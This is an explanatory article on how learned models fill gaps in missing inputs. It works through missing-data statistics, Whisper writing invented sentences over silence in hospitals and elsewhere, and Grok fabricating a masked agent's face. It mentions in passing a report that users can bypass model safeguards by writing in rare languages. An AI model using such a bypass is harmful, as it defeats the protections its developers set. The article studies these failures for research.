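# How machine-learning models fill gaps in incomplete inputs, and what this does to developers' control

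## What a learned model does when information is missing

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a recording, a photograph or an application form, into an output, such as a transcript, a label or a probability. Its developers fit the calculation to examples instead of writing it by hand. Most models return an output for any input in the right format, even when the input lacks information that a correct output depends on. A speech recogniser can produce sentences from a silent recording, and a credit model can score a form with an empty box. Gap-filling means producing an output that depends on information missing from the input, without marking that information as assumed. The alternative is abstention, in which the model returns a refusal, an empty output or a statement of what is missing.

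A model fills gaps in its input using what it learned in training. Its designers didn't specify what to fill in, so this affects how much control developers have over their models. Statisticians worked out much of the theory for tables with empty cells long before today's systems existed, and a table is still the easiest example to follow.

### Fitting a model to examples

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A lender's program might contain a line that sends back any form without an employment entry. If the programmer forgot that case, the program might well stop with an error.

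A learned model has no such line. Its developers choose a family of calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights. They collect examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, and they pick a loss function, a rule that scores how far an output lies from the correct one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights to bring down the average loss over the n examples:

average loss = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

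Here f is the model, each x is an input and each y is the correct output for it. Textbooks call this method empirical risk minimisation, and *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) calls it the workhorse of machine learning. The large neural networks behind current language and image systems work on the same principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections when it makes mistakes, and that the network uses patterns it learned from the data rather than ones someone coded.

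Developers specify a learned model with a set of examples and a scoring rule, called the loss. They can inspect both without finding any instruction for handling missing inputs. The loss also does not constrain the model's outputs on inputs unlike the examples, so two models with equal scores can behave differently on those inputs, which researchers call underspecification.

If a model is fitted to minimize squared error, the best possible prediction for an input is the average outcome among all cases that share that input. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 90 of whom failed to repay, and its application form collects no useful information. The best-scoring model predicts a 9% chance of non-repayment for everybody. That 9% is a learned default (as in "default setting"), which is what a model tends to output when the input contains little information. Statisticians call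 this a prior.

### Gaps in the input and gaps in the training data

An input has a gap when it lacks information needed for a correct output. Training data has a gap when a situation, or a correct response, appears in it rarely or never. Either gap can occur without the other. A blurred photograph of a number plate lacks information even if the model was trained on a million blurred plates. A sharp photograph of a fox contains enough information to identify the animal, but a classifier trained only on dogs and cats has no correct label for it.

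The fox comes from Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of what happens when the data in use differs from the data in training. The training distribution is the range and frequencies of situations that the training data represents, and an out-of-distribution input is one unlike those. In symbols, the trouble starts when

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y),

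where P(x, y) is the probability of meeting input x together with correct output y. Tamang and colleagues separate two ways for this to happen. In a covariate shift the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not: the training dogs sat on grass, and now a dog in a raincoat stands against a dark background. In a semantic shift the relation between inputs and answers changes, as with the fox. The usual argument for trusting a fitted model is that, with enough examples, average loss in training approximates average loss in use. That argument assumes the two distributions match. Where they do not, a low training loss guarantees nothing.

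How a model handles missing information depends on whether its training data had similar omissions. If the training set contained many loan applications with an empty employment box, along with what became of the borrowers, the model could learn how people who skip the box tend to repay. If every training form was complete, an empty box is out of distribution, and something else has to fill it, perhaps the mix of applicants on the complete forms or a constant that a programmer chose for empty cells.

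*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) describes the best possible predictor as a function of both the values present and which entries are missing. A form with d fields has 2^d possible patterns of presence and absence, so a form with twenty fields has over a million. Josse and colleagues add that a training set of complete records supports prediction only for the pattern with no blanks.

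### Averaging over the possible values

There is a standard formula for predicting when a value is missing. Consider each value that the missing entry could have, make the prediction for each, and average the results, weighting each value by how often it occurred in training among cases that match on everything else:

P(outcome | what is present) = Σ P(outcome | what is present, missing value = v) × P(missing value = v | what is present)

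The sum runs over all possible values v and becomes an integral for a continuous quantity such as income.

Here is an invented example. In the lender's training data 80% of applicants had a job. Of those with a job, 5% failed to repay, and of those without one, 25%. A new form arrives with the employment box empty and nothing else of use on it. The formula gives

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 4% + 5% = 9%.

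A model fitted to forms with no employment question reaches the same 9%, because 90 of the 1,000 borrowers fail to repay (40 of the 800 with jobs and 50 of the 200 without). So a model doesn't need to calculate the average as a separate step. Minimising the loss on inputs that lack the information is enough to produce it.

Filling in the most likely value also gives a different result from averaging. Here that value is "employed", which would give 5%. Filling in the mean of a numerical field can also give the wrong prediction. Josse and colleagues take a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome equal to its square, plus noise. When the quantity is missing, squaring its mean of 1/2 gives 1/4, but the best prediction is the average of the squares, which is 1/3. The error arises because the relation is curved, as are most relations that people want to model.

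### Missing at random and not at random

The 9% is correct only if the people who leave the box empty resemble those who fill it in. Suppose they do not, and 80% of them are in fact unemployed. The true rate among them is then

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 1% + 20% = 21%.

Out of 1,000 such borrowers, the lender expects 90 to default, but 210 do. The 9% was calculated correctly from real records, but it relied on the false assumption that people with and without jobs are equally likely to leave the employment question blank. If four in five applicants have jobs, as in the training data, those without jobs must be sixteen times as likely as those with jobs to skip the question.

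The distinction goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data incomplete. Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is absent depends only on things the analyst can see. They are missing not at random if it also depends on things the analyst cannot see, such as the absent value itself. The terms are confusing because data lost by pure luck are called "missing completely at random", and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, complain that the literature has used "missing at random" inconsistently. Stef van Buuren's textbook, in the section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, gives the example of a weighing scale. If its batteries run out, the lost readings are missing completely at random. If it fails more often on soft surfaces and somebody noted the surface,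 they are missing at random. If it fails more often under heavy objects, they are missing not at random, and the remaining readings are too light on average.

In the lender's case, suppose that young applicants skip the box more often, that age is on the form, and that within each age group people with and without jobs skip it equally often. The data are then missing at random, and the formula still works. If 60% of applicants under 25 have jobs, and the repayment rates for each employment status are the same at every age, the formula gives an applicant in that group who leaves the box blank an estimate of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%, which is correct. But if people skip the box because they have no job, weighting by age or any other visible field may not correct the estimate.

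The lender can't tell from the forms which situation it is in, because they don't record the employment of people who left the box empty. But it doesn't need to know. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguishes a prediction that uses only the values present from one that also uses the fact that a value is absent. In the lender's case, the first prediction is 9% and the second is 21%. To reach 21%, the lender can treat "blank" as a third kind of answer and record how often such borrowers fail to repay. The paper shows that this works whatever the reason for the blanks, given enough data and a flexible enough model. In its medical example, doctors want to predict severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say, so a missing answer can itself be a sign of the injury.

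This remedy works only if blanks arise in use for the same reasons as in training, a condition that developers easily break. Catoire and colleagues call such a failure missingness shift, and one cause is well-meant data cleaning. If the lender's staff telephone past applicants to complete the old records, the training set looks better but loses the information that the blanks carried. A change to the form can instead remove that information from blanks in use. If the employment question moves to a second screen, where all applicants are about equally likely to skip it, 21% becomes too high and 9% is right again. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) gives a similar warning even for models designed to rely as little as possible on fields that are often empty.

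### Uncertainty that more data removes, and uncertainty that it does not

Even if the 21% is correct, the lender does not know whether a particular borrower will repay. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) summarises the usual division of such uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from information the model lacks and can be reduced, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from data that are fundamentally unclear and cannot be reduced. If the lender has seen only 40 borrowers without jobs, its estimate of their 25% failure rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 4,000 borrowers, the error would be about 0.7 points, so this uncertainty is epistemic. Uncertainty about whether the next jobless borrower will fail to repay is aleatoric, because it remains however precisely the lender knows the rate.

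The empty employment box does not fit this scheme well. The uncertainty looks aleatoric, because more records of other people will never reveal this applicant's employment, yet a phone call would resolve it. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that when a chatbot user leaves something out, more training data cannot supply it, but a follow-up question might. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise treats most aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only within a chosen modelling framework, because a model that tracks more variables can find structure in what looked like noise. Radioactive decay is an exception, because physical law makes it random.

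Young (2026) states this difficulty as a theorem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In one example, a hidden coin is either heads or tails, and measurements can be taken at two places. At place 0, each measurement is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin. At place 1, the measurement shows the hidden coin. All the training data comes from place 0, and the task is to predict the measurement at place 1. The prediction is still fifty-fifty after a million training examples, but one observation from place 1 is enough to determine it. The standard mathematical measure counts this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, even though more data of the same kind never reduces it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes.

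To learn the difference between 9% and 21%, a lender needs some blank forms with known outcomes. If it trains only on complete forms, collecting ten times as many will make its estimate of the 9% more precise but won't move it towards 21%. A handful of blank forms in a huge dataset may not be enough. Young shows that if a share η of n training examples comes from the informative source, the examples provide essentially no benefit until η is at least of the order of 1/n.

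### Predict, detect and correct

Developer control here means the developers' ability to predict what a model will do, detect when it does something else, and correct it. A line of arithmetic is enough to predict what a model will do with one empty box and two employment statuses, but nobody can do that calculation in advance for a model with millions of possible inputs and no list of the gaps that matter.

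Gap-filling is hard to detect even in the small case, because a 9% estimate that rests on an assumption looks the same as one computed from a complete form. The lender would have to record which forms had blanks, wait for the loans to run, and compare the estimates with the outcomes. A common shortcut is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but Young proves that this can fail badly. Under one idealised kind of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero although the real uncertainty remains. Under another, it reflects the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its size.

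Once somebody notices the problem, the lender can easily correct it by making the box compulsory or by retraining the model with "blank" as an answer.

For general-purpose AI systems, Bengio and colleagues find that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and cannot give robust, quantified assurances that it will avoid harmful ones. One reason they give is that the training objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, only partly overlaps with what developers want, such as accurate and helpful answers. They also find that testing before release cannot reveal every way a model may fail. Safeguards that developers add after the initial training may not work on all inputs, and users can sometimes get around them by writing in a language that was uncommon in the training data.

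## A speech recogniser that writes sentences over silence

The correct transcript of a silent recording is empty, so any words a speech recogniser writes over silence are wrong. This makes gap-filling easier to count in speech recognition than in most other fields. Researchers have mostly counted it in Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022 for anyone to download and run. Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser available, but it covers 99 languages and its licence allows commercial use. Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that one version, large-v3, gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

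### How Whisper turns sound into text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe how they trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, together with the transcripts that accompanied it. The model has two parts. An encoder takes a stretch of up to 30 seconds of sound and turns it into a large set of numbers that summarise it. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's summary and the tokens already written:

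P(transcript | sound) = P(token₁ | sound) × P(token₂ | token₁, sound) × P(token₃ | token₁, token₂, sound) × …

Deleting "sound" from the right-hand side leaves the formula for a language model, a program that continues a text with likely next words. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". In training they sometimes also gave it the preceding transcript, hoping it would learn to use that context where the audio was ambiguous. They suspect that the decoder accounts for part of Whisper's robustness.

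Bayes' rule shows why a strong language model helps with unclear speech and does harm when there is no speech:

P(transcript | sound) ∝ P(sound | transcript) × P(transcript)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor measures how well the sound fits a candidate transcript, and the second measures how common that transcript is. Whisper does not compute the two factors separately, but a model that fits its training data well gives roughly the same answers as one that does.

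Suppose "thanks for watching" is a hundred times as common in the training transcripts as "thanks for washing". A clear recording of "thanks for washing" might fit that phrase 10,000 times better than the other, which makes the odds 100 to 1 for "washing". A mumbled recording might fit it only five times better, which makes the odds 20 to 1 for "watching". The hum of a fan fits both phrases equally badly, so the odds return to the 100 to 1 ratio in the training transcripts, and the choice between the phrases depends entirely on the decoder's learned default.

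An empty transcript is also a possible output, and for the hum of a fan it should score well above the others. Silence usually contains all the information a recogniser needs to output nothing. Whether Whisper outputs nothing depends on the text paired with silence and noise in its training data, so the gap here is mostly in that data and not in the input.

### How rarely the training data pairs silence with an empty transcript

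Radford and colleagues included segments without speech in Whisper's training data, at a reduced rate, and trained the decoder to mark them with a special no-speech token. But the data also contained examples of the wrong response. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, point out that nobody curated the web transcripts by hand, so silence, noise or music may come with arbitrary text. A subtitle file might, for instance, show a credit to its translators over the closing music. When Radford and colleagues inspected their worst data sources, they found many transcripts that covered only part of the audio or did not line up with it.

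Whisper's developers caught one such learned default before release. Early versions of the model produced plausible but almost always wrong names for speakers, because many training transcripts include the speaker's name and the 30 seconds of audio the model receives rarely reveal it. The developers removed this behaviour by briefly training the models further on transcripts without names. This was possible because transcripts with names were easy to pick out, whereas captions that don't match any speech are harder to find in 680,000 hours of audio.

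Most other speech datasets contain hardly any silence, because their makers keep only the parts of recordings where somebody talks. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and flagged those where it repeated a token six or more times, or wrote words although a separate program found no voice. He flagged 33 clips from GigaSpeech, a set of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to speech, and 4,376 from AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but is not cut to speech. A developer who trains on data like GigaSpeech gives the model almost no examples where the correct transcript is empty, and one who tests on it will conclude that the fault is rare.

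Word error rate, the standard score for speech recognisers, does not help either, because it is undefined for a silent recording. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken, which in this case is zero.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

The largest count comes from Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They assembled 301,317 sound files without speech, mostly from AudioSet, removing any whose labels mentioned voices, singing or music, and added artificial noise and pure silence. Whisper's Large-v3 model wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 of the files (40.3%).

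"Thank you" (24.8%) and "thanks for watching" (10.3%) together made up about 35% of the texts that Whisper wrote over these sounds. Less frequent texts included "subtitles by the amara org community" (Amara is a subtitling platform) and "hello everyone welcome to my channel". Barański and colleagues conclude from the wording that training on video transcripts is a strong factor. They did not trace the phrases to particular training files, but the subtitling credit is hard to explain any other way.

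The type of sound had only a limited influence on whether Whisper wrote text. Across six broad categories, from animals to background noise, between 31% and 49% of files produced text. Length mattered more. When the team cut or joined 200 files to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. At every length, it reproduced the original file's text less than a third of the time. The text does sometimes match the sound, however. "Meow" is among the common outputs, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives an example of a dog's barking transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog".

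If the decoder causes the problem, a recogniser without one should write less text over noise. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Calm-Whisper* on UrbanSound8K, a public set of 8,732 short recordings of city noise. Large-v3 produced some output for 99.97% of them. Conformer-CTC, which labels each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank and has no separate text-writing decoder, produced output for 13.52%. The two models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not prove that the decoder is the cause, but like the repeated phrases, it suggests so. Newer recognisers have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files in a set of noise recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%.

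### Invented sentences in real conversations

In practice, the risk comes from pauses in ordinary recordings. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of this problem. It tested the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered in spring 2023 on 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews, about 40% of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

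To find hallucinations without checking every transcript by hand, the researchers ran each segment twice, days or weeks apart. Correctly transcribed words stay the same, while invented sentences tend to change. When one speaker talked about bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This method misses inventions that are identical in both runs, so the true rate in their sample may have been higher.

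They judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. In 19%, Whisper added violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; in 13%, it made up names, relationships or illnesses; and in 8%, it added text such as website addresses or thanks to viewers (a few transcripts fell into more than one group). After a sentence about a boy and an umbrella, it wrote that he had killed a number of people. After one about Cinderella dancing with the prince, it wrote "Thank you for watching!" Hallucinations were more common for speakers with aphasia, whose recordings contain longer stretches without any voice. That fits the account above, since Whisper has no speech to transcribe during a long pause, just as in a silent recording.

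Hospitals were adopting Whisper at about the same time. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press article by two reporters, one of whom, Schellmann, also co-wrote the aphasia study, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla required clinicians to check and approve each note, but its tool erased the original audio, which the company said was for data safety, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could check it only against memory. The article also describes a different recording, for which the transcript included a medication that does not exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

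Nobody knows how often this happens in clinics, partly because consultations are confidential. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports hallucinations in Whisper's output but describes them as not widespread. Its main concern is plausible mishearings, such as "left" for "right" in the name of a tooth. In August 2026, Stanciuc reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* on a review of AI note-taking tools in general by the patient organisation Healthwatch England, which found that 27 were in use and none was regulated as a medical device.

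### Why the measured rates run from 1% to 100%

Careful studies of how often Whisper hallucinates have reported rates of 1.4%, 40% and nearly 100%. Much of the difference comes from the recordings they used. Koenecke and colleagues found the 1.4% rate in segments that contain speech, while the other two rates are for recordings that contain none.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as an output. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room, at six noise levels and seven lengths. The model wrote words for 26 of them, or 61.9%. For the other 16 it still wrote something, such as a lone full stop, so if any output counts as a failure, it failed on all 42. With so few clips, each one changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points.

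Another question is whether to count text that Whisper's own software would have discarded. By default, the software discards a segment if the decoder gives the no-speech token a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the transcript's tokens is below −1. The second number measures the decoder's confidence in its text, and −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Radford and colleagues combined the two tests because the no-speech probability alone was not reliable enough. But Aparin and colleagues found that the decoder often has high confidence in hallucinated text, which is enough to keep the segment. Stock phrases easily get high confidence because their words are predictable, as "watching" is after "thanks for".

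Three teams ran large-v3 on the same UrbanSound8K recordings. Wang and colleagues counted any output. Aparin and colleagues counted only output that passed the two-part filter. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded every clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6, regardless of the model's confidence in the text. Each rule discards more than the one before, so the rates fall in the same order.

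| Study | Recordings | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | 13,140 segments of interviews | Invented phrases or sentences | 1.4% |
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 files without speech | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output | 100% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | Text left after the no-speech test alone | 76.1% |
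| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Output that passes the two-part filter | about 96% |
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Any output | 99.97% |

For someone deploying Whisper, the relevant figure is how often it invents text on their own recordings with their software settings. They will probably have to measure this themselves.

### Filters around the model

The simplest remedy is to remove silence from a recording before Whisper transcribes it. A voice activity detector, a small separate program, finds the parts that contain speech and passes only those to Whisper. Another remedy is to search the finished transcript for known hallucinations and delete them.

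Barański and colleagues compared the two methods on short recordings that Whisper transcribes without error. They attached noises before or after the speech, which raised the word error rate to 104.8%, so the transcripts contained more errors than the speakers had spoken words. A speech detector called Silero brought the rate down to 8.0%, while an older one, WebRTC, left it at 68.3%. Deleting repeated text and listed phrases brought it to 17.1% on its own and to 6.5% when combined with Silero.

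Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their phrase list because people do say it, although it was the most common hallucination. Lists also miss hallucinations their makers have not yet seen. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from a much smaller set of 1,200 noise recordings, and it lowered the average hallucination rate on three other sets only from 47% to 44%. A speech detector lowered it to 5.2%.

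Detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a recent version of Silero classified only 61% of environmental noises correctly, so up to two in five could reach Whisper as speech. All of these safeguards are outside the model's weights, so whoever sets up the system has to remember to include them. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no setting for the no-speech threshold or the confidence threshold. A company that tests Whisper with OpenAI's own software and then moves it to faster servers can lose the filter without changing the model.

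A few researchers intervene inside the model while it runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala identified the components of the decoder's internal numbers that distinguish noises that produce text from noises that don't, and removed them. The average hallucination rate fell from 47% to 0.85%, but the altered Whisper rejected 10.5% of clear English recordings as containing no speech, up from 0.04%. When they applied the change only if Whisper already gave some probability to "no speech", the hallucination rate was 4.1% and Whisper rejected 2.9% of clear speech. Aparin and colleagues altered the encoder's numbers instead, and cut the hallucination rate on a mixed test set from 86.9% to 27.3%. English transcription got only slightly worse, but on one Chinese test the share of wrong characters rose from 9% to 60%, partly because they had built their tool without Chinese speech.

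### Training on silence, and on the phrases themselves

The gap is in the training data, so the natural correction is to train Whisper further on noise with empty transcripts. Wang and colleagues trained the whole decoder this way on 105 hours of noise and music without speech. The hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a standard set of English audiobook readings, rose to 100%, the score of a recogniser that never writes anything. They had much better results when they changed only three of each decoder layer's twenty attention heads (components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one). This left the hallucination rate at 15.5% and raised the word error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

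LibriSpeech is an easy test of whether a model has lost some of its ability to recognise speech, however, because its readers speak long, clear English sentences. For a harder test, Zolkepli gathered 40,891 phrases, in 100 languages, that Whisper is known to hallucinate, and had text-to-speech programs read out the ones that recur. A good recogniser should write "thank you for watching" when somebody says it and write nothing when the only sound is a fan. Large-v3 recovered 69.8% of the spoken phrases. A Malaysian version of Whisper, whose developers had added noise to its training, wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips but recovered just 41.1% of the phrases. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeats a word or phrase. Its developers had also trained it further on Malay, which probably explains some of these failures.

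Zolkepli's own experiment gives cleaner evidence. He trained large-v3 further in 33 configurations, once with noise, silence and ordinary speech, and once with the same material plus 22,845 correctly transcribed clips in which the hallucinated phrases were actually spoken. With the extra clips, the model wrote words over real voice-free recordings less often in 31 of the 33 pairs, and recovered more spoken phrases in 32. The table shows the configuration he considers best, with and without the extra clips.

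| Model | Words written on 4,421 real voice-free clips | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, LibriSpeech | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3, unchanged | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Malaysian version | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% | 168.1% |
| Best configuration, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Best configuration, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

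The last of these models wrote words on only 2.4% of the room-tone clips, or one clip in 42. It improves on the original Whisper on both halves of the problem but does not solve it. The model still writes words on nearly half of the real recordings without a voice, and it is worse than the original across the 58 languages. This configuration is also one of the two exceptions among the 33 pairs, because the version without spoken phrases wrote much less over silence, but that version also missed half of what people said.

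The gain is harder to interpret for two reasons. Zolkepli measured recovery on synthetic voices from the same pipeline that produced the training clips, and he acknowledges that the models may have learned something about the voices as well as the phrases. The two training sets also differ in their share of empty transcripts (77% against 47%), so some of the gain may come simply from training on more speech. Adding an equal number of ordinary sentences would show how much.

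A developer who relied on training loss would have chosen the wrong model. The loss was generally lower when the training set left out the spoken phrases, because that set had more empty transcripts, which are easy to predict. An English-only accuracy test would also have missed most of the damage to other languages.

### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

Human transcripts are expensive, so developers often have Whisper transcribe a large body of audio and train a new model on these transcripts, called pseudo-labels. The model that produces the pseudo-labels is called the teacher, and the new model is called the student. Zolkepli names Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper as students trained this way. NVIDIA used a similar method to build Granary, a speech dataset in 25 languages, and trained its Canary and Parakeet recognisers on it.

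These developers know that Whisper hallucinates, so they filter the pseudo-labels. If the teacher transcribes a stretch of music as "thank you for watching", the filter detects the phrase and deletes the clip. The student is then not trained to output that phrase for music, but it isn't trained to output an empty transcript either. Almost all of its remaining training clips contain speech, which is the same condition that produced the fault in the teacher. When the student later receives music, its decoder has been trained to produce fluent text and has seen very few examples where the correct output is empty.

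This argument rests on how the datasets are made, and Zolkepli did not measure hallucinations in any of these students. Some evidence points the other way. Wang and colleagues report that Distil-Whisper's developers found it less prone to hallucination than the original on long recordings. NVIDIA also added non-speech audio to Canary's training to reduce hallucination, so its students are trained on some silence. How much of the fault remains in each model still has to be tested.

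In 2022, Radford and colleagues wrote rules to remove transcripts made by older recognisers from Whisper's training data. They looked for signs such as text all in capitals or without a single comma. Whisper's own transcripts have normal capitals and punctuation, so rules like these would miss them. Its hallucinations are easier to spot, and a developer who finds them can replace them with correct transcripts instead of just deleting them. Zolkepli kept 3,656 real recordings of the kind that make Whisper fail, gave them empty transcripts, and used them as training examples.

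## Faces and medical scans rebuilt from partial images

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, as she started to drive away from a group of agents in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos. Users of the social network X soon uploaded frames to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked it to remove the mask. In *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, Tuquero (2026) found that Grok filled in part of the man's face. The altered pictures that spread online looked like photographs, and one version showed him smiling.

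The name "Steve Grove" spread along with the pictures. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that it was unclear where the name came from, but it brought a wave of anger on at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. One, who looks somewhat like the invented face, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and told Tuquero he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The other is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. NPR and other news organisations have since identified the agent as a third man.

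Neither report traces the viral pictures to an account, and NPR says only that the main one appeared to come from Grok. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so a clear picture can still be useless for identifying anybody.

The frames from Minneapolis were missing information, unlike the silent recordings used to test Whisper. A mask hid the lower part of the agent's face, so no amount of training could have enabled Grok to draw it correctly. Blurred photographs and fast medical scans are also missing information, but this is much harder to see than a mask.

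### A search for a face that fits the blur

An earlier program, PULSE, turned tiny blurred portraits into large sharp ones. Menon, Damian and colleagues at Duke University published it in 2020. It could enlarge a 16 × 16 pixel image to 1,024 × 1,024, producing 4,096 output pixels for each input pixel.

PULSE generates a new face to match the blurred picture instead of sharpening the picture itself. Its generator is a neural network trained on photographs to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic face. The program shrinks the generated face to the size of the input, measures the mismatch, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. It repeats this until the shrunken face closely matches the input. If the search starts from different random numbers, it can end at a different face that matches just as well.

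In June 2020 somebody gave PULSE a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. A dark face in bright light and a pale face in dim light can shrink to the same few pixels, so the input did not determine the skin colour and the generator used its learned default. The developers acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, and thought it had probably inherited this from the generator's training photographs. PULSE's own test could not reveal the error because it only checks whether the generated face shrinks to the right pixels, which this one did.

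### All the images that fit a measurement

Mathematicians call the recovery of an image from an incomplete or noisy record an inverse problem, and write it as

y = f(x) + e

Here x is the true image, f is the process that measures it, e is noise and y is the resulting record. For PULSE, f shrinks a portrait, and for the Minneapolis video it deletes whatever is behind the mask. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoder" for any program that reconstructs an image from y, a broader meaning than the word has when applied to Whisper.

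Usually more than one image could have produced the same record. The feasible set is the collection of all plausible images that fit it:

F_y = all plausible x such that f(x) + e = y for some noise e of the expected size

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records wave patterns, from coarse to fine, that add up to the image, rather than recording pixels directly. A two-pixel image has two such patterns, the sum of the pixels and their difference. Suppose a patient's true image is (9, 1), a bright spot beside dark tissue. A full scan records a sum of 10 and a difference of 8, and a computer uses these to recover the pixels exactly: (10 + 8)/2 = 9 and (10 − 8)/2 = 1. A scan that takes half as long records only the sum.

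Suppose the two pixels were equal in every training image. A model trained on those images will return (5, 5) for this patient, and the bright spot disappears. Comparing this answer with the scan does not reveal the error, because 5 + 5 = 10, the value the scanner measured. The model's answer differs from the truth by (−4, +4), and the scanner cannot detect errors that add up to zero. More training images with equal pixels would not fix this, and neither would a larger model.

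The size of the feasible set depends on what counts as plausible. If the developers treat the training images as a complete list of what patients look like, only (5, 5) fits the measurement and the problem seems to have a unique solution. If they allow any brightness from zero up, the feasible set runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Its diameter, the distance between its two most different members, is then √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

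### Why accuracy on one patient causes an error on another

Iagaru and colleagues define a hallucination as the transfer of a false detail. The true image is x, but the decoder returns x + d, where d is the false detail. Both x and x + d must be plausible images. Adding d can also remove a real detail, as when the model erased the bright spot.

Most of their results concern consistent decoders, whose outputs agree with the measurement up to the expected noise. Such a decoder can transfer only details that barely change the measurement. Suppose the noise is always smaller than ε. The true image x produced the record y, so f(x) lies within ε of y. The decoder's output x + d also fits the record, so f(x + d) lies within ε of y as well. Therefore f(x) and f(x + d) differ by at most 2ε. If the noise in the two-pixel scanner stays below 0.5, a consistent decoder can invent only details that change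 the sum by at most 1.

They then prove exactly when a consistent decoder with realistic outputs will put the false detail d into x. Two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

- for at least one value of the noise, the decoder returns x + d when x + d really is the true image;
- over the whole range of noise considered, its error on x + d stays below a threshold η, which is at most half the size of d.

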